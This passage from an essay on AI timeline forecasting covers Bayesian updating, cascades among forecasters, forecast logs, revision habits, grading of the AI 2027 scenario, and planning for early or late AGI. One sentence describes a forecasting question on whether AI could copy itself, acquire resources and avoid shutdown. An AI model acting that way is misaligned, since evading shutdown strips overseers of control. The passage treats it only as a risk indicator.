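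Autumn 2025 seems closer to the stable condition than the unstable one, since the Epoch index had shown only one clear change of pace since early 2023, the speed-up of April 2024. Single releases are also noisy evidence, and students overreacted most when changes were rare and the evidence was noisy. Suppose there was a 10% chance that progress had slowed in a given quarter, and a disappointing release was 1.5 times as likely if it had. The release should then have raised the probability of a slowdown to 14%. Anyone who declared after GPT-5 that AI had hit a wall went much further than that.

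Late 2026 may be closer to the experiment's unstable condition. AI now speeds up some of the research that produces it, and companies have paused and restarted large training runs, so the pace could change more often than it used to. METR's work inside Anthropic is also more direct evidence of the pace than a product release. If the comparison holds, the experiment suggests that people will now react too slowly. But the comparison involves a good deal of guesswork, because the students knew the chance of a switch and AI forecasters have to estimate it.

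### Forecasters who moved too little

Many AI forecasts have been underestimates. The MATH and MMLU results surprised other forecasters besides Lifland. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts predicted the best AI scores on both tests by mid-2025. The superforecasters gave AI a 9% chance of scoring as high as it did on MATH and a 7% chance on MMLU, while the AI experts gave it 21% and 25%. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of that at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%.

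These three failures are related, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. A forecaster who underestimated those improvements would miss on every test. Still, the misses continued. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its current panel was substantially underestimating progress. That fits Todd's finding that superforecasters and AI experts had both been too cautious over the previous eighteen months.

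A forecaster who underestimates progress may have underreacted to news or may have started from a mistaken view. The institute's two results don't show which happened, because they come from different panels.

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031, even though the passing of time without AGI would by itself have pushed it later. Such a run would have been surprising if he had reacted fully to each piece of news, so it suggests that he underreacted. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some of the moves came from his own modeling and his definition of AGI changed during the period. After April 2025 he moved his median later, so he cannot have been underreacting the whole time to news that pointed to earlier AGI.

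The card experiment offers a possible reason for underreaction to major results. Suppose a result is ten times as likely if AI progress is fast as if it is slow. Under the fitted rule, people would treat it as only about five times as likely, so a forecaster who began at 50% on fast progress would move to 84% when she should move to 91%. If AI advances in occasional jumps with quiet stretches between them, overreacting to the quiet and underreacting to the jumps would both make her expect too little progress. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how forecasts can swing too much from week to week and still be too cautious over several years.

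Not every AI forecaster fits this pattern. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of 2025, and Greenblatt's update that year was about the right size. The pattern is an average tendency among students, sports fans and traders, so it is a poor guide to what any particular forecaster did.

### One report, several converts

All these experiments tested people who answered alone. AI forecasters read one another's writing, work together and argue in person, so the same piece of evidence can reach one person by several routes.

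Suppose a forecaster at 50% reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if AI progress is fast as if it is slow. She moves to 75%. She then hears that two colleagues she respects have also moved from 50% to 75%, and she counts each move as new evidence of the same strength. Her odds are now 27 to 1, or 96%. That would be correct if the colleagues had each seen separate evidence, but if they had read the same report, she should have stayed at 75%. When they see that she is at 96% and raise their own forecasts again, the group approaches certainty because of one report.

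Lifland and Kokotajlo have both attributed some changes in their forecasts to the influence of other forecasters. They may have been right to listen, since a colleague's good argument is a good reason to change a forecast, and copying someone who knows more usually improves it.

Spending time around people who hold a view is a worse reason to change a forecast, because it doesn't require learning their reasons. Lifland attributes one of his forecast changes at least partly to being around people who expected AGI sooner.

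It is much harder to say whether a shared mood moved the whole field. Contagion could explain why the forecasters FutureSearch followed mostly moved in the same direction at the same time, but so could independent reactions to the same models. Nobody has tested AI forecasters with an experiment like the smoke-filled room study. The forecasters would have to write down a probability privately after each major release, once before reading what anyone else thought and again afterwards.

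## Keeping a forecast over several years

A forecaster who wants to maintain one estimate for years needs a written routine, if only to avoid forgetting, as Lifland did, why a forecast changed. Much of the work comes before the first review.

### What to write down first

The record starts with the event and any condition on it, such as the absence of a deliberate slowdown. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% chance to a 90% one, depending on the context. If the event doesn't happen on time, a forecaster can always say that it almost happened or will happen eventually, and both excuses are easy to make about AGI. A forecaster who wrote "an 80% chance by the end of 2032" may still believe in 2033 that AGI is coming, but she can't count the forecast as a success. If she later prefers a different milestone, she should forecast both at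 the same review to see how much of any change comes from the new definition.

She should then write down probabilities for several fixed dates, perhaps the ends of 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2050, and assign the remaining probability to later or never. Recording only a year loses too much detail. When the AI Futures Project plotted its authors' old medians, it often had no record of when in the year a forecast fell, so it assumed the middle. That assumption can be off by six months, half the size of Kokotajlo's move from 2027 to 2028.

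A forecaster can also record her expectations for the near future. In December 2024, a writer at the AI blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for the end of 2025, and a year later found them somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. The writer thought they had made the opposite mistake in earlier years, but couldn't check because they had registered no clear predictions then. Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, but wrote on the Redwood Research blog that he wished the company had also predicted what would happen before then.

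In a January 2026 post on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland invited forecasts of the year's benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion. A month later, Lifland and Kokotajlo listed what they would watch and the values that would match the pace of *AI 2027*.

| Indicator | Value by the end of 2026 at the pace of *AI 2027* |
| --- | --- |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | 1.9 times |
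| Leading company's annualized revenue | $55 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion |
| Time horizon at 80% success, by their older model | about 3 working weeks |
| The same, by their newer model | about a year |

This is more than most forecasters offer, but it covers only one pace of progress. A time horizon of two working weeks, for example, would mean that progress was a little slow by the older model and very slow by the newer one. A forecaster also needs a column for slow progress, and a rough probability for each result under each view, before she can tell how much such a result should change her forecast.

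### One review, worked through

Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. She gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by her deadline if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow, so her overall forecast is 40%. She puts the chance of it arriving in the first year at 15% if progress is fast and 1% if it is slow. The first year then passes without AGI.

She deals with the elapsed time before she looks at any other news. A year without AGI had an 85% chance under fast progress and a 99% chance under slow, so her probability of fast progress falls from 50% to 46%. The chance of arrival by the deadline falls within each world too. In the fast world it is now 55/85, or 65%, and in the slow one 9/99, or 9%. Her new forecast is:

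0.46 × 65% + 0.54 × 9% = 35%

She waits until then to open the list of indicators. Taken together, they match what she had predicted for the slow world, and she had judged such a result twice as likely in that world as in the fast one. That lowers her probability of fast progress to 30% and her forecast to 26%.

| Step | Chance that progress is fast | Chance of AGI by the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
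| At the start | 50% | 40% |
| After a year without AGI | 46% | 35% |
| After the indicators | 30% | 26% |

The passing year lowered her forecast by five percentage points, and the indicators lowered it by another nine. If someone later finds a fault in one of the tests, as METR found in its own method, she can revise the nine points without changing the five. She can also work out in advance how good news would change her forecast. Indicators twice as likely under fast progress would have raised it from 35% to 44%, higher than where she started despite the year that had passed.

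The ratio of two applies to the list of indicators as a whole. If she had three indicators and counted each as separate evidence with a ratio of two, the combined ratio would be eight and her forecast would drop to 14%. That would be too large a drop if one cause, such as a late delivery of chips, had held back all three.

A forecaster should log each change to her forecast, with the old and new numbers, the reason, and what would make her reverse it. She should mark separately any change that came from a new argument or a correction to her arithmetic. Otherwise, when she reads the log a year later, she may mistake her own rethinking for a response to new developments in AI.

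A forecaster who uses a computer model should log its output separately from her own forecast. In January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than his model's. His median for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. When he adds hardware research to the model, he will need to remove that part of his own adjustment, which he can do only if he knows how large it was.

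These adjustments are partly guesswork. In August, Brendan Halstead thought his model's 70% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident, and he lowered it to 60%, partly to allow for unknown errors. Lifland had made a similar correction in April 2025 and later thought it had been right. But a forecaster can also use adjustments to keep a number she likes. If she finds in her log that the adjustment grows whenever the model's date moves, so that her own date stays the same, she has stopped using the model.

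Greenblatt also distinguishes between what he believes on his own and what he believes after deferring to other people. The probabilities he states are usually closer to his own view, to avoid a cascade in which everyone defers to everyone else. After he defers, his distribution is a bit wider and its median is later. Recording both numbers would help a group notice when several members had changed their forecasts because of one another.

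### How often to revise, and by how much

The best evidence on revising forecasts comes from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people who forecast world politics without seeing one another's answers. They could revise a forecast at any time until the question closed. The study covered 481 questions, which were open for a median of 81 days.

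The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is twice the square of the probability that the forecaster gave to the wrong answer. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. They measured each person's habits on a random half of the questions and tested whether those habits predicted accuracy on the other half. An untrained forecaster with average habits would score 0.36. The next table shows how that score changes when one habit at a time is set to one standard deviation below or above the average.

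| Habit | Low value and score | High value and score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts per question | 1.1, scoring 0.39 | 2.8, scoring 0.33 |
| Average size of a change | 10 points, scoring 0.33 | 31 points, scoring 0.39 |
| Share of entries that repeat the last forecast | 1%, scoring 0.35 | 37%, scoring 0.37 |

Accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps. The superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 11 points at a time, while everyone else made two forecasts and changed theirs by 20 points.

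Forecasters who revised in small steps mostly had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that small steps make a forecaster accurate. People who revised often started out no more accurate than others but became more accurate than them later. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's last forecast as if each change had been 20–30% larger, scores improved by 0.3% on average, which suggests that people had, if anything, moved too little.

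This seems to contradict Augenblick and Rabin, who found that forecasts in a tournament from the same period moved about 20% too much, but both findings can be right. If a forecaster raises her forecast ten points and then lowers it ten, stretching both changes leaves her last forecast where it was, so the recalculation shows only that people ended too close to where they had begun. Augenblick and Rabin's test also counts the movement up and back down.

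About half of the participants, chosen at random, took an hour of training on base rates, combining sources and updating. Their accuracy improved by roughly 8–10%, and according to Scientific American they also revised their forecasts more often and in smaller steps than the untrained group. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the correlations.

The advice to revise constantly probably does not apply to a forecast that may stay open for decades. Frequent revision was most closely linked to accuracy in the last third of the time a question was open, when the answer was near, and an AGI forecaster may spend many years in the first third. The tournament also averaged scores over the days a question was open, so a two-month delay in reacting to important news would affect most of the days on an 81-day question but less than 2% of them on a ten-year question. Sarma and colleagues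 add that a forecaster can be well calibrated on short, well-specified questions and badly calibrated on long, vague ones, and no AGI forecast has yet resolved. The value of a careful first forecast seems more likely to carry over, since a bad start takes longer to correct when feedback is slow.

A review every three months seems a reasonable compromise, frequent enough for a field in which models change within months but without fifty reviews in a quiet year. The rule that movement should match the reduction in uncertainty gives a rough size for a normal change. A forecaster at 40% for a deadline ten years away has an uncertainty of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Spread evenly over 40 quarterly reviews, that is 0.006 per review, and its square root gives a typical change of about 8 percentage points. Most quarterly changes should be smaller, because the jump to 100% when AGI arrives accounts for part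 of the total.

### How much early signs can settle

An indicator can bring two forecasters closer to agreement only if they expect different results from it. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress toward AGI can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI late. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company with longer timelines. Scores could rise for years as both expected, giving neither a reason to change its forecast.

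In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure how much early signs would reduce disagreement about AI risk. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group gave it about a 20% chance and the sceptics about 0.1%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants' own conditional forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point on average.

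The institute has had more success finding better questions than resolving the disagreement. For its work on conditional trees, it asked experts which events would change their view of AI risk, and arranged those events in branching sequences. A small group of superforecasters judged the resulting questions for 2030 to be, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms, though they may still not be very informative in absolute terms. Both studies concerned catastrophe. Disagreements about dates should be somewhat easier to settle, because forecasts of early dates can be checked once those dates pass.

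Some events are still worth listing as reasons for an extra review. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would force people to revise the assumptions behind late dates. But they advise governments against policies that take effect automatically when a milestone is reached. AI has already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The same caution makes sense for a private forecast, where a listed event should prompt a review but not determine its result.

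### *AI 2027* as a test case

*AI 2027* was a public attempt at much of this. It set out a detailed scenario, and in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with events. They estimated that progress on the numerical predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

The individual results varied a good deal. In the scenario, AI scored 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while the best actual model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than the leading company's did in the scenario. When its authors graded the scenario again in August 2026, they estimated that overall progress was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's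 pace.

They turn the pace into a date by stretching the calendar:

time needed in reality = time needed in the scenario ÷ pace

In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI automates coding about 21 months later, in early 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would take 32 months, until December 2027, and superintelligence would move from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allow for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moves the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The table applies the calculation without this adjustment to several of their grades.

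| Pace | Where it comes from | Coding automated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 58% | Lowest overall figure for 2025 | April 2028 |
| 65% | Headline figure for 2025 | December 2027 |
| 75% | Kokotajlo's figure in August 2026 | August 2027 |
| 84% | Median of the single predictions for 2025 | May 2027 |
| 90% | Top of the August 2026 range | March 2027 |

The dates span more than a year, and a good part of the spread comes from choices about how to grade. The result for the same year is 84% if all fifteen predictions count equally and 58% if they are averaged within each category first. Equal weighting gives the higher figure because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which mostly kept pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average within categories first because they consider computing power less central than what AI can do. That choice is sensible, but it matters as much as anything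 they learned in the following six months.

The two gradings also covered different sets of predictions. In August the authors removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, on which AI had fallen well behind, so the rise from 65% to 70–90% doesn't show that AI sped up by that much. They kept their failed prediction about public attention to AI, though one of them later accepted that public attention has no bearing on how fast AI improves. Leaving that prediction out would have given earlier dates.

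A mistaken starting point can also distort the measured pace of progress. One score, for how much AI speeds up software research, was only 17%. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the score was low mostly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the level of the speed-up, and much less because of how it had grown. The forecast came out before METR's study found that AI tools slowed programmers down, and the AI Futures Project now thinks the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the beginning of the year. Measured from the old starting point, the speed-up seems barely to have grown during 2025, even though it did. For METR's time horizons, the published forecast curve contained an error. The horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters'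 model that matched the scenario.

Other people can grade the same scenario differently. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, put reality about one month behind the scenario, which had been published six months earlier. That is roughly 83% of the scenario's pace.

The most serious weakness is that the predictions for 2025 and 2026 barely test the scenario's most important claim, that automated research then leads to superintelligence within a year. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly describes AI getting better at coding, which many people with later timelines also expected. The claim about superintelligence could be false even if every earlier prediction came true. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that the 2026 indicators would not let them be highly confident about whether this takeoff would begin in 2027. Still, grading the predictions exposed specific errors, including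 one in their own chart, that a vaguer forecast would have hidden.

### Telling other people

Ord expects the title of *AI 2027* to cause trouble when 2027 ends. If nothing dramatic has happened, people who read the year as a prediction may dismiss the forecasters and everyone else who warned about AI. He thinks people who work on AI risk could lose much of their influence this way.

The AI 2027 team did say it was uncertain about the year, and Astral Codex Ten announced the scenario under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland has since argued that a scenario may fairly use the forecaster's most likely year if it falls roughly between their 15th and 85th percentiles and they are open about the choice. One critic replied that 2029 or 2030 would have been more prudent, since the public would have found even those dates startlingly soon. Another reader thought it right to warn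 people that a grave risk could come early, even if the chance of that was below 50%. In his AXRP interview, Lifland accepted that the name had helped focus attention on the year more than the team had expected, but he thought many readers had rightly concluded that AGI could come quickly.

His defence works better for the scenario than for its title. A story needs dates, and people who read all of it could find the caveats, but those who heard only the title got the year without them.

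Giving a range avoids most of this problem. Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another suggestion is to give the dates by which arrival is 25%, 50% and 75% likely, as American universities do with the test scores of the students they admit. For Kokotajlo's curve of March 2026, these would be about late 2028, 2030 and late 2036. One sceptic doubted that most of his friends would follow three numbers, and for them Ord's sentence is probably better. His sentence also lets a forecaster move her median by a year without seeming to reverse herself.

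### Planning for early and late arrival

A broad forecast does not justify picking whichever date one prefers. Ord compares a minister who does so to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. He also rejects waiting for certainty, because it will probably come too late for anything except hasty action. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that are useful on any timeline, such as building the expertise to evaluate AI systems, and stating which other policies assume an early or a late date.

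Ord recommends that individuals hedge between early and late arrival of transformative AI. His example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He thinks people who work on AI risk already lean heavily toward early arrival, and probably undervalue new research fields, doctorates and organisations whose benefits come slowly.

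Greenblatt agrees with much of this but thinks most people should still concentrate on early arrival. He puts the chance that AI research is fully automated at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He thinks that if it happens that soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the danger will be greater, and plans made for today's world will still apply. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AGI comes late, more so than work aimed at late arrival would if AGI comes early.

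The disagreement depends largely on how much more a given effort achieves if AGI comes early. With a 25% chance of early arrival, the early case deserves more weight only if the same work would do more than three times as much good as in the late case. Greenblatt's reasons make a factor of that size plausible for research on controlling AI, but less so for a new academic field, which may achieve nothing within two years. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the objection that much of the effort should go into improving the long-run future, and that such work may achieve more if AGI comes late.

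A campaigner for a pause in frontier AI development argues that most timeline updates change nobody's decisions. On this view, the danger has been close enough to act on for years, and a plan that depends on every small revision is too fragile to be worth pursuing. The campaigner has seen people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse. One reader objected that most people in government don't yet expect powerful AI soon, and that careful forecasts have helped persuade some of them.

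Ord's book shows how far the campaigner is right. Suppose the author's next-best project is half as valuable as the book but has its effect immediately. The book remains the better choice until the chance that it comes too late reaches 50%. Raising this chance from 20% to 30% in a review would be a large update, but it would not change the decision. Someone who shared Greenblatt's 50% for five years, and thought the automation of AI research would make the book worthless, would have no reason to prefer either project. Differences as large as the one between Ord and Greenblatt can therefore decide what a person should work on, but quarterly changes rarely will. Most people could work out the probability at which they would change their plans, and look at the forecasts again only when one comes near it.
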